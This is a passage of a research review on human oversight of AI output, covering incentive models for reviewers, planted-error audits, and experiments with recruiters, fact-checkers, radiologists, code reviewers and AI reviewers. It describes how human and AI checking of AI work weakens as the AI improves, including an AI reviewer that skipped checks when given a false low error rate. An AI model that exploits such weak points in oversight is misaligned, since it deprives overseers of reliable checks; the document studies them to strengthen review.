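The obvious remedy is to make the reviewer bear the full harm. With a stake of 5, she would check everything until the AI was 96% accurate. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) proposes fining employees who approve defective work. If audits find only some defects, the fine must equal the damage divided by the chance of detection. Such a fine is easy to write into a contract but hard to enforce. If a defect does $1,000 of damage and audits find one in fifty, the fine has to be $50,000.

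### Giving the reviewer the last word

Athey and colleagues ask what an organisation can do without changing anyone's pay. In their model, a firm chooses a project, and most projects are so bad that picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. The best project for the firm is worth $B$ to it and $\beta b$ to its employee. The employee's favourite is worth $b$ to her and $\alpha B$ to the firm. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie between 0 and 1, and equal 1 when the firm and the employee want the same thing.

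The AI finds the firm's favourite with probability $E$ and otherwise finds nothing. The employee learns what the projects are worth with probability $e$, at an effort cost of $g(e)$, and she must choose her effort before she knows whether the AI has found anything. Then whichever of them lacks authority reports to the other, who decides. If the AI decides, her best effort satisfies

$$(1 - E)\,b = g'(e),$$

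because her work matters only when the AI finds nothing. If she decides, it satisfies

$$(1 - \beta E)\,b = g'(e).$$

When she makes the final decision, her work also matters in the other cases, because she can replace the AI's choice with her own. She therefore works harder under this arrangement, unless $\beta$ is 1. Under either arrangement, she works less as the AI improves.

When both sides want the same thing, this is the first-order condition of the basic model, with $1 - E$ as the AI's error rate. Athey and colleagues work through the case in which effort costs $e^2/2$ and $b$ is 1. The firm then gets $B$ with either no AI or a perfect one, and less than $B$ with any imperfect AI. If the AI succeeds half the time, for example, the firm gets three quarters of $B$.

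If interests differ and the AI has authority, the firm prefers a less reliable AI when $E$ is below $1 - 1/(2\alpha)$, and it prefers no AI when $E$ is below $2 - 1/\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.8$, those limits are 0.375 and 0.75. If the employee has authority, the firm shouldn't use the AI unless $E$ is at least $\alpha$.

These results rely on an employee who makes full effort when there is no AI, and who works without knowing whether the AI has found an answer. The AI in this model never gives a wrong answer, so if she could wait for its report, she would need to work only when it found nothing. Her effort in those cases wouldn't depend on $E$, and a better AI would never hurt the firm. The model is therefore much better suited to AI whose failures are hidden than to AI that reports them.

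The third option is a biased AI. For example, suppose the employee cares less about the outcome ($b = 0.6$), $\alpha$ is 0.9, $\beta$ is 0.8 and the AI succeeds 40% of the time. The biased AI always recommends a project that is worth 70% of $B$ to the firm and, to the employee, a tenth as much as her favourite project.

| Arrangement | Her effort | Firm's payoff, as a share of $B$ |
|---|---|---|
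| No AI | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Unbiased AI, which decides | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Unbiased AI, employee decides | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Biased AI, employee decides | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The biased AI gives worse advice but benefits the firm more, because the employee works hard to avoid having to follow it. Athey and colleagues call this an antagonistic AI. It motivates her only if she makes the final decision, because when the AI decides, her effort doesn't depend on what it recommends.

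(Their quadratic example has the ratio of the two efforts upside down in the condition for choosing who decides, which makes AI authority look best in every case it covers. By their own payoff formulas, the employee should decide when $\alpha(2 - E - \beta)$ is greater than $1 - \beta E$. That happens when the firm would be content with her choice but she would dislike the firm's.)

Reviewers' extra effort can work against what the firm wants. In Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), Athey describes hiring managers who prefer people like themselves and are given an AI trained to avoid that preference. The AI's recommendations annoy them, so they read every application and use what they find to argue for the candidates they would have favoured anyway. If the firm let the AI overrule them, they would stop trying.

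### Paying for accuracy

Pay is the more common way to get people to try. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) model an employee who can work carefully and always succeed, or do the minimum and succeed some of the time. In their main version, AI makes both kinds of work easier, especially the minimum. They add that the results are similar if AI instead makes minimal work succeed more often. That version fits review, where doing the minimum means passing the AI's output unread and succeeding as often as the AI does.

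Suppose the employer pays $w$ for each correct output and nothing for a wrong one, and careful checking costs the reviewer $C$. She gets $w - C$ if she checks and $(1 - p)\,w$ if she doesn't, so she checks only if

$$w \ge \frac{C}{p}.$$

Most of this pay is for the AI's work, because a reviewer who read nothing would still collect it whenever the AI was right. The table's figures are for a case where a correct output is worth $100 to the employer, a wrong one is worth nothing, careful checking costs the reviewer $1, and she has no better job to go to.

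| AI accuracy | Pay needed per output | Profit if the employer pays for checking | Profit if it relies on the AI | Team accuracy under the more profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2 | $98 | $50 | 100% |
| 80% | $5 | $95 | $80 | 100% |
| 90% | $10 | $90 | $90 | 100% or 90% |
| 95% | $20 | $80 | $95 | 95% |
| 99% | $100 | $0 | $99 | 99% |

Checking is worth the effort until the AI is 99% accurate, because until then it prevents more than $1 of loss per output. But the employer stops paying for it once the AI is 90% accurate. In general, checking is worthwhile while the AI's error rate is greater than the cost of checking divided by the value of the output. The employer pays for it only while the *square* of the error rate is greater than that ratio.

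Both the employer and the reviewer can lose when the AI improves. If a 92% AI replaces the 80% AI, the employer stops paying for checking and its profit falls from $95 to $92. The reviewer, who used to get $5 for $1 of effort, gets nothing. Fahn and colleagues describe this as a move from good jobs to bad jobs, and note that an employer may be unable to prevent it if staff use AI tools without permission. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find the same effect in investment work. Better AI raises what a worker must earn above the cost of her effort, because the investment is more likely to succeed even if she shirks.

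Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. In their result, as Yin and colleagues describe it, the pay needed to keep reviewers checking is again inversely proportional to the AI's error rate. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative says a rational employer might respond by limiting or delaying its use of advanced AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The table shows why each response can make sense, since an employer offered the 92% AI does best to keep the 80% one or, if it can't, to stop paying for review.

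The initiative also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. According to the formula, if the 90% AI's errors could be anywhere, the employer must pay $10 for each correct output. If the errors are all in one recognisable fifth of the outputs, the AI is wrong half the time there. The employer then needs to pay only $2 per output for that fifth and nothing for the rest, which need no checking, so average pay drops from $10 to 40 cents.

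### Can a cleverer contract help?

Yin and colleagues extend the result to reviewers who can choose any amount of effort. If pay rises linearly with measured accuracy and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, keeping her effort above a given level requires expected pay of at least some constant divided by $p$. Their second theorem covers every pay rule based on measured accuracy, including spot checks, batch bonuses and comparisons between reviewers. The minimum expected pay for a reviewer indifferent to risk then grows more slowly as $p$ falls, with the logarithm of $1/p$, but it still has no upper limit. It grows faster for a reviewer who values each extra dollar less than the last.

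The second theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because its proof requires one pay rule to work at every level of AI accuracy, while an employer can change its rule when it buys a new AI. Suppose that a reviewer who checks with effort $e$ catches a share $e$ of the errors and finds the work as unpleasant as losing $e^2$ dollars. Suppose also that the employer wants four fifths of the errors caught.

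With a 99% AI, a bonus for each correct output would have to be $160, although the effort is worth only 64 cents. If the employer instead pays by the month, the reviewer could get $1,200 for 1,000 outputs, minus $160 for every error she lets through, but never less than zero. She then chooses almost exactly the same effort, lets through about two errors a month and earns about $880, or 88 cents per output. The fines cost her little on average because she rarely incurs one, and her monthly pay nearly always covers them.

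Paying for accuracy stops working when errors are too rare for the employer to tell from a month's results whether the reviewer was trying. If the AI is 99.99% accurate, even a reviewer who reads nothing lets through only one error about every ten months. To keep her checking, a month without errors would have to earn her about $16,000 more than a month with one. The method fails sooner if the employer rechecks only a sample, because the employer then sees fewer of the errors. Somebody also has to do the rechecking, and that person's work may need checking too.

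### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose to pay for something else. The employer puts wrong answers into a random share of the AI's outputs on purpose, and pays the reviewer a bonus for each of these planted errors that she corrects. If $s$ is the share of outputs with a planted error and $b$ is now the size of the bonus, a reviewer who is indifferent to risk chooses the effort that satisfies

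$$s\,b\,q'(e) = c'(e).$$

This is the first-order condition of the basic model with $s\,b$ in place of $R\,p$, so it no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. The reviewer doesn't know which outputs contain planted errors, so she has to check all of them equally hard, and the employer decides how often that effort is rewarded. The next table compares the two ways of getting her to catch 80% of errors, with the same effort cost as before and planted errors in 2% of outputs.

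| AI accuracy | Bonus per correct output | Expected pay per output | Bonus per planted error | Expected pay per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $8 | $7.68 | $80 | $1.28 |
| 98% | $80 | $79.68 | $80 | $1.28 |
| 99.9% | $1,600 | $1,599.68 | $80 | $1.28 |

Doubling the share of planted errors halves the necessary bonus and leaves expected pay at $1.28. But the employer has to prepare more planted errors, and the reviewer spends more of her time on outputs that aren't real work. Planted errors that she misses do no harm, because the employer knows where they are.

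Under this scheme a better AI can't make the team less accurate. The reviewer's effort stays the same, so she always misses a fifth of the AI's own errors, and team error falls in proportion to the AI's error rate. Planted errors may also help with the tendency to overlook rare things, because with the 99.9% AI they raise the share of outputs containing an error from one in a thousand to about one in fifty.

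In simulations with survey data and protein data, Yin and colleagues found that their scheme reached a given statistical precision for 70% to 80% less money than the alternatives. The simulated workers responded to pay as the model assumes, so these savings assume the model is right. The scheme still did better than the alternatives when the workers responded between a quarter and three quarters as strongly as the employer expected.

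The main practical danger is that reviewers learn to recognise the planted errors. A reviewer's effort depends on how likely she thinks it is that an ordinary-looking output contains a planted error. If she can spot half of the planted errors at a glance, only about 1% of the remaining outputs contain one, so she halves her effort on those outputs and misses 60% of the AI's own errors instead of 20%. If she could spot every planted error at a glance, she would not check any of the other outputs.

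Yin and colleagues suggest two sources of planted errors. An employer can alter correct outputs, which is easy to do at scale but may produce mistakes unlike the AI's own. Or it can reuse real AI mistakes that reviewers caught in the past, which are realistic but scarce, especially if the AI is accurate. Numbers are hard to alter well because a small change may fall within the tolerance a careful reviewer would allow, while a large one stands out. It matters less if a planted error is easy to correct, as long as finding it takes the same careful reading as finding a real one.

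Airports have used planted errors for years. Software called threat image projection inserts pictures of guns, bombs and knives into X-ray images of passengers' belongings, both to make threats less rare and to measure how many the screeners catch. At many airports, under European Union rules, screeners who catch too few must retrain. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 of these images. They found visible flaws in 24% of the images and implausible scenarios, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, in 26%. In total, 34% had at least one of the two problems. These problems were much more common in images of loose items in trays (65%) than in images of bags (8%).

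Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the projected threats on average. If they recognised some of these as fakes, they would catch a smaller share of real threats. But busy screeners probably notice fewer fakes than the raters, who judged only 14% of the images to look artificial in general, even though they had just spent an hour learning what flaws to look for.

An employer that plants errors also rewards reviewers only for finding the kinds of error it plants. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught most wrong digits but few misapplied rules. An employer that planted only wrong digits would be paying reviewers to compare digits, and its records would overstate how well they caught other errors.

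### A bonus for thinking independently

An employer might instead reward people for working without the AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) models a person who can follow the AI without effort or solve a problem herself with some effort. She should solve it herself only if her chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than the effort, valued in money, divided by what she earns for a right answer. If the effort feels like losing 1p and a right answer earns 6p, she solves the problem only when she is at least 17 percentage points more likely to be right than the AI. In theory, a bonus for right answers reached without the AI removes this bias towards following it if the bonus equals the value of the effort divided by her chance of being right.

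Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 people recruited online, 60 for each of three pay schemes. Everyone had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or went to another screen to pick their own. The researchers selected the photographs so that people did better than the AI on ten, the AI did better on ten and the two were about equal on ten. Each scheme paid at most £1.80 on top of a fixed fee.

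| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra pay if reached independently | – | 3p | 6p |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose their own answer but gave the AI's | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people do better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
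| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses led participants to accept the AI's answer far less often, but many went to the second screen and entered the same answer there. Some of them must have honestly agreed with the AI, but participants also wrote that they did this for the money.

The evidence that accuracy changed is much weaker. Holstein and colleagues report the overall differences as highly significant, but they are about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, differences that small are usually indistinguishable from chance. It would take several thousand people per group to produce the reported test statistics, so the weighting of the data seems to have exaggerated the precision. The gain of 7.4 points on the images where people do better than the AI is more promising, but at a quarter of a standard deviation it could also be due to chance.

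The targeted bonus also slowed people down, and they reported more mental strain. Multiplying accuracy by images completed gives about 16.3 correct answers per person with no bonus, 17.0 with a bonus on every image and 15.4 with the targeted bonus. An employer that wanted the most correct answers would have preferred not to target the bonus, though targeting it might have suited one that cared about the error rate.

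The AI's accuracy was the same for all three groups, so the experiment doesn't test whether bonuses become less effective as AI improves. It does illustrate a weakness of paying for independence, since reviewers who copy the AI still earn the bonus whenever the AI is right. Copying the AI would never earn them a bonus for catching planted errors.

### Paying for skill as well as effort

Reviewers who are willing to check also need the skill to do it, and keeping them in practice costs money too. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff check work with an automated checker that sometimes breaks down. Staff lose skill without practice, and practice takes time away from faster automated work. A better checker makes human skill less valuable while it is working, so the organisation pays for less practice.

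In their numerical illustration, an organisation with the least informative checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the most informative checker, the organisation detects 99.3% while the checker works but only 21.5% when it fails, because it has stopped paying for routine practice. The organisation bears all the harm from its errors and plans ahead correctly, so it has chosen to accept the risk of this drop, much as the reviewer with a full stake chooses to let some errors through.

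An organisation that bears only part of the harm pays for less practice. If the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, an organisation in the model pays for practice only if it bears at least 3.4% to 6.1% of the harm, depending on how long each interruption lasts. A regulator could instead require reviewers to keep enough skill to detect half of all errors during any interruption. For an organisation that bears all the harm, this requirement costs nothing extra with the less informative checkers and about 15% of its total costs with the most informative one.

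Some regulators already require practice. In the United States, a licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who works fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the controls.

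## What experiments and records show

The models make three testable predictions: as an AI becomes more accurate, reviewers will put less effort into checking it, they may suddenly stop checking, and the team may end up less accurate.

A fair test has to assign AIs of different accuracy to people at random, because organisations that buy a better AI probably also differ in their staff and cases. The researcher needs to know the right answers to tell how often people should have agreed with the AI, as well as how often they did. She also has to measure effort, because a better AI can make a team less accurate even when everyone tries as hard as before, and if she recorded only final decisions she could mistake this for laziness. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows how accuracy can fall without any drop in effort when the AI's evidence overlaps with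 the person's own. If a recruiter and an AI both rate a candidate highly because of the same mathematics degree, and the recruiter treats the AI's advice as an independent opinion, the recruiter counts the degree twice.

### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua did all three. Besides the recruiters whose AIs were 75% and 85% accurate, one group worked without AI and another had an AI that he built from the true answers, which was right more than 99% of the time. Each group had 45 or 46 people. The candidates came from an OECD survey that had tested adults' mathematics, so he knew who was good enough to interview.

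Everyone judged four applications alone, then eight with their AI and with feedback after each decision, then 32 without feedback. His main results cover those last 32 and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures below are the average of the group without AI plus his estimated differences between groups, adjusted for recruiters' characteristics.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Over 99% AI |
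|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Team accuracy | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Recruiters were right about one percentage point less often with the 85%-accurate AI than with the 75%-accurate AI. If the two AIs had the same true effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time (p = 0.52). The data are compatible with anything from a four-point loss to a two-point gain from the better AI. Dell'Acqua's model predicted a loss of 0.6 points at one effort cost and a gain of 1.9 points at another, and the data don't distinguish between these predictions. He would have needed roughly 1,500 recruiters in these two groups, instead of 81, to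 detect a one-point difference reliably.

The headline result is based on the other measure, which also counts recruiters' rated confidence in each decision. A right decision made with extreme confidence scored 10, and a wrong one made with extreme confidence scored 1. Recruiters with the 75% AI scored 0.21 points higher, with a p-value of 0.06 or 0.05 depending on the adjustments. Dell'Acqua had registered both measures in advance. But this result is weak evidence on team accuracy. Turning 1% of decisions from confidently wrong to confidently right would add only 0.09 points, so more than half of the gap must come from how sure recruiters were rather than how often they were right.

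The evidence on effort is much stronger. Recruiters spent 38% less time on each application with the 85% AI than with the 75% AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They clicked about as often with both, so with the weaker AI they seem to have spent longer thinking about the same sections rather than opening more. Time also rose by half from no AI to the 75% AI, then fell back with the 85% AI, a pattern some of the models allow for.

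The behavior of the group with the nearly perfect AI doesn't fit the models well. A well-informed recruiter who cared about her time would have accepted the AI's advice without checking it. But these recruiters took as long as the group with the 85% accurate AI, still clicked about eight times per application, and went against the advice in 15% of cases, nearly always mistakenly.

Overruling good advice, which the simple formula for team error leaves out, also explains why recruiters with the 85% AI scored about ten points below that AI alone. Dell'Acqua doesn't report misses and spoiled answers separately, but the first two rows of the table imply them, if the adjusted figures can stand in for plain shares:

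| | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors the recruiters missed | 5% | 48% |
| Correct answers they overruled | 31% | 22% |
| Missed errors, as a share of all applications | 1% | 7% |
| Spoiled answers, as a share of all applications | 23% | 18% |

On these figures, the miss rate rose about ninefold. A rise to five thirds of its earlier value would have been enough to cancel the AI's improvement, but overall accuracy hardly changed because recruiters also turned fewer correct answers into wrong ones. The earlier miss rate of 5% is probably too low, which weakens what would otherwise be strong support for the effort model. People who were right 72% of the time on their own are unlikely to have caught 19 in 20 of the AI's mistakes, especially when their instructions described those mistakes as close calls. A small inaccuracy in either row would change the miss rates a lot.

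Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that Dell'Acqua changed the description of the AI along with its accuracy. He told one group that their AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the other that theirs had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Recruiters may have responded to this wording rather than to the stated accuracy. The practice rounds can't have helped them much in judging the difference, since the better AI would get only about 0.8 more applications right out of eight, on average. Collins suspects that the accuracy result wouldn't replicate, but thinks the results on time and effort are more likely to.

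Dell'Acqua attributes the advantage of the weaker AI to experienced recruiters. Compared with working alone, they gained 3.1 points with the 75% AI and 1.0 with the 85% AI, while less experienced recruiters gained 0.4 and 2.5 respectively. Experienced recruiters may well have more to contribute when they pay attention, but these differences are also small enough to be due to chance.

Dell'Acqua cites the study as a 2022 working paper in a summary for the HBS AI Institute, and nobody seems to have published a replication.

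### Fact-checkers who can see how sure the AI is

A much larger experiment found the same drop in effort without a drop in accuracy. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, last revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements, earned 35 cents per correct answer and could win a further $20. The screen showed a link to a Google search and an estimate by OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that the statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely to be true were true.

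All participants had the same AI, but its reliability varied between statements, and they could see how reliable it was for each one. When the AI rated a statement 90% likely to be true, they were in effect working with a 90% accurate AI.

Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its estimate was 50%. Yet their accuracy rose with the AI's confidence, from 62% when its estimate was 50% to about 79% when it was 81%. Statements the AI was confident about may also have been a little easier for people, but the researchers found that this made only a small difference.

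Under the convexity test described earlier, advice can't lower gross value if the curve that relates accuracy to the AI's estimate is convex. Agarwal and colleagues found that this curve was approximately convex. They then used it to predict how accurate 2,000 new participants would be under five arrangements, and every prediction was within two percentage points of the actual result. In this task, then, people put in less effort when the AI was confident, but not by enough to outweigh the benefit of better information.

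The second stage also compared people who saw the AI's estimates with people who didn't. Those who saw them took 8% less time and were about 10% less likely to consult outside sources, but they were right 72.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for those who didn't. The researchers estimate that this reduced effort made participants' own information less reliable mainly on statements the AI rated false, and had almost no effect across all statements combined.

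A bigger problem was that participants gave the AI too little weight. When its confidence was above about two thirds, they would have done better by accepting its answer. They trusted themselves too much, rather than particularly distrusting the AI. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's estimates would raise it by 0.1.

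The best arrangement was therefore to accept the AI's answer automatically when it was confident and leave the other cases to people. Accuracy was then 74.9% if people saw the AI's estimates for their cases and 74.7% if they didn't, so showing them the estimates made almost no difference.

Agarwal and colleagues also project what would happen with better AIs, assuming that people respond to a given estimate in the same way whichever AI it comes from:

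| AI | AI accuracy | Projected team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked to state a probability | 67.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without web search | 80.4% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% |

Team accuracy rises as the AI becomes more accurate, but more slowly than the AI's own accuracy. Teams are more accurate than the two weaker AIs alone, but less accurate than the two stronger ones. The best AI's real accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, because the answer key was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers examined. The projection leaves out effects that build up with experience. If people grew careless after months with an AI that was almost always right, the last row would overstate team accuracy.

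### What radiologists do with their time

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists diagnosed patients from chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes without. The researchers compared the radiologists' diagnoses with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

In Agarwal and colleagues' study, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident and hurt when it was unsure. Reduced effort probably doesn't explain the harm, because an unsure AI gives radiologists little reason to stop looking. Agarwal and colleagues find that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight. They also find that radiologists treated it as independent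 of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray, and so counted the same evidence twice, as in the model of overlapping evidence.

Evidence on how AI affects the time radiologists spend is mixed. The clinician in Huang and colleagues' illustration worked faster with AI, but that is only one person. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung.

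The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Their diagnostic speed stayed about the same, even though the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. One would expect them to get faster if they had come to accept findings without looking properly. Patient mortality didn't change either. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues therefore found no clear sign of reduced scrutiny, but they can't rule it out, because speed is a crude measure of attention and mortality is a crude measure of diagnostic accuracy. For example, speed could stay the same if a radiologist spent less time questioning the AI and more on the rest of the scan.

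### Code reviewers

The code review records in *Habituation at the Gate* have a similar weakness. Yu and colleagues studied 11,429 reviews over seven months and found that reviewers of AI-written code approved more of it over time and commented less. They also checked several alternative explanations.

Reviewers' approval rate for AI-written code rose from 30.7% in January 2025 to 41.7% in July. In the same projects, their approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so they didn't simply become more lenient. Shorter submissions don't explain the rise either, because the AI's submissions didn't get shorter. Approval depended more on how many AI submissions a reviewer had already handled than on the date, which would be unexpected if better code were the only cause.

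Habit and learning could explain that last result equally well, because reviewers find out how good the AI is by reviewing its work. Yu and colleagues prefer habit partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most, by more than ten points, also cut their comments most, by about half a comment per review. Reviewers whose approval rates were stable wrote about as many comments as before.

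But the records don't establish that reviewers' effort fell, let alone why, because comments are a poor measure of scrutiny. Reviewers often comment to point out problems, so someone who reads better code just as carefully as before will find fewer problems, comment less and approve more. The code may well have improved, since all four of the main AI tools received updates during the period.

The median delay between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time when nobody was looking at the code, so it doesn't show how carefully reviewers read it. Yu and colleagues suggest that submissions waited longer and got less attention once a reviewer reached them, which is plausible if workloads grew. Testing this would require logging reading time, or planting known defects and counting how many reviewers miss.

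### AI reviewers with stated costs

Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers showed the clearest threshold. The reviewer almost always checked either nothing or everything, and it switched between the two near the 4.5% error rate at which a full check became worthwhile.

The experiment couldn't measure the effect on accuracy directly, but it can be estimated from the number of full checks at each error rate. Reviewers who looked up all nine figures caught every planted error. If drafts had contained errors at the stated rates, and reviews that fell short of a full check had caught nothing, team error would have been zero at an AI error rate of 10%, about 2.3% at 5% and about 1.5% at 2%. Team accuracy would thus have fallen as the AI's error rate dropped from 10% to 5%, then partly recovered as the rate dropped to 2%. Models with a fixed price for inspection show the same pattern, and here it doesn't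 depend on reviewers being tired or bored.

Lijo also tested what happens when the reviewer has the wrong error rate. He used 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% and told the reviewer that the rate was either 30% or 3%. When told 30%, the reviewer made at least one lookup in every review and let no errors through. When told 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained an error. Based on the time values in its instructions, the reviewer with the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to missed errors.

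The reviewer corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed, so the whole effect came from lookups it didn't make. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs still contained an error.

When Lijo gave the reviewer no error rate, it went to the other extreme and checked every figure in 20 drafts. It corrected none because none were wrong. The drafting AI had made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Drafting plus review took 3.2 times as long as having the stronger model write the brief alone, and was no more accurate. Lijo calculated that about 67 error-free briefs would have been enough to show that checking wasn't worthwhile at these prices.

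It is doubtful how far any of this applies to people. Lijo tested only one model, few human reviewers know how many minutes their choices take, and the recruiters with the nearly perfect AI behaved quite differently.

### Other experiments

In the image-search experiment by Matzen and colleagues, described earlier, team accuracy rose with AI accuracy even though people caught a smaller share of some errors. This is the most direct evidence so far against a general decline in team accuracy. But each image was quick to check, and a decline seems more likely when a thorough check takes an hour.

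In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) varied the accuracy of an AI. Each transcript in the study came from a 1950s game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person. Participants read it, guessed who was telling the truth, then saw the AI's guess and could switch to it. The AI was right for 20%, 40% or 60% of the transcripts, and only some participants knew the figure.

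The 60% AI made participants much more accurate than they had been alone, whether or not they knew how accurate it was. The 40% AI didn't help. The 20% AI made participants less accurate, but only if they didn't know its accuracy. More accurate advice was therefore more useful, but Bhattacharya and colleagues had people make their own guess before seeing the AI's, so the effort problem was unlikely to arise. Each AI was also used with different transcripts, so one can compare people's guesses before and after the advice, but not the final accuracy of the three groups.

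The timing of the AI's advice may matter. Someone who has already done the work can't save effort by relying on the AI, although she might still have worked less carefully if she knew advice was coming.

Other studies provide only indirect evidence because they compare people with and without AI, or change something other than its accuracy. Lijo re-analyses an experiment in which consultants worked on a business problem that researchers had picked because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, in an average of 38 minutes. With GPT-4, 70.6% did, in 31 minutes. With GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts, 60% did, in 26 minutes. The consultants may have overrated the AI, or they may have had too little at stake to check it properly. Lijo says the published data can't distinguish between these explanations.

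Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues found that researchers who checked published findings with AI assistance detected fewer major errors and gained no measurable advantage in return. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, published in AI Frontiers, describes 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses reviewing past intensive-care cases. An AI's predictions strongly influenced their judgements, sometimes making them much worse. Either reduced scrutiny or misplaced trust could explain both results.

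There is better evidence that people respond to the effort a check requires. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, some participants had the extra work of typing in the right value whenever they flagged an error. They made fewer corrections than the others and accepted more wrong figures. The AI's suggestions were no better for this group, so its accuracy can't explain the difference.

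Teams are often less accurate than their AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review of many experiments, found that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone, unless the researchers had divided the work between them in advance. Only three experiments had done so, too few to show that dividing the work helps. The review's main finding does not show that teams get less accurate as their AI improves, because a team can be less accurate than its AI at every level of AI accuracy and still improve whenever the AI does, as in the projections for fact-checking.

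Evidence for the second is much thinner. The table sets each study against the three predictions.

| Study | Does effort fall as the AI improves? | Is there a sharp threshold? | Does team accuracy fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell'Acqua, recruiters | Yes in time, from the 75% to the 85% AI; no in clicks | No; they kept checking an AI that was right over 99% of the time | Unclear; one point lower, possibly by chance |
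| Agarwal and colleagues, fact-checking | Yes; 40% less time when the AI is certain | None visible in the averages | No; it rises as the AI becomes surer |
| Agarwal and colleagues, X-rays | Not clear | Not tested | No sign; AI helps when confident and harms when unsure |
| Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, lung scans | No sign; speed is stable while rejections fall | Not tested | No direct measure |
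| Yu and colleagues, code review | Possibly; fewer comments, but the code may have improved | Not tested | No measure |
| Lijo, AI reviewers | Yes | Yes, near the break-even error rate | Implied by the counts, not observed |
| Matzen and colleagues, image search | Partly; people catch fewer of some errors | None visible | No; it rises from 87% to 97% |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues, lie detection | No measure | Not tested | No sign; better advice helps more |
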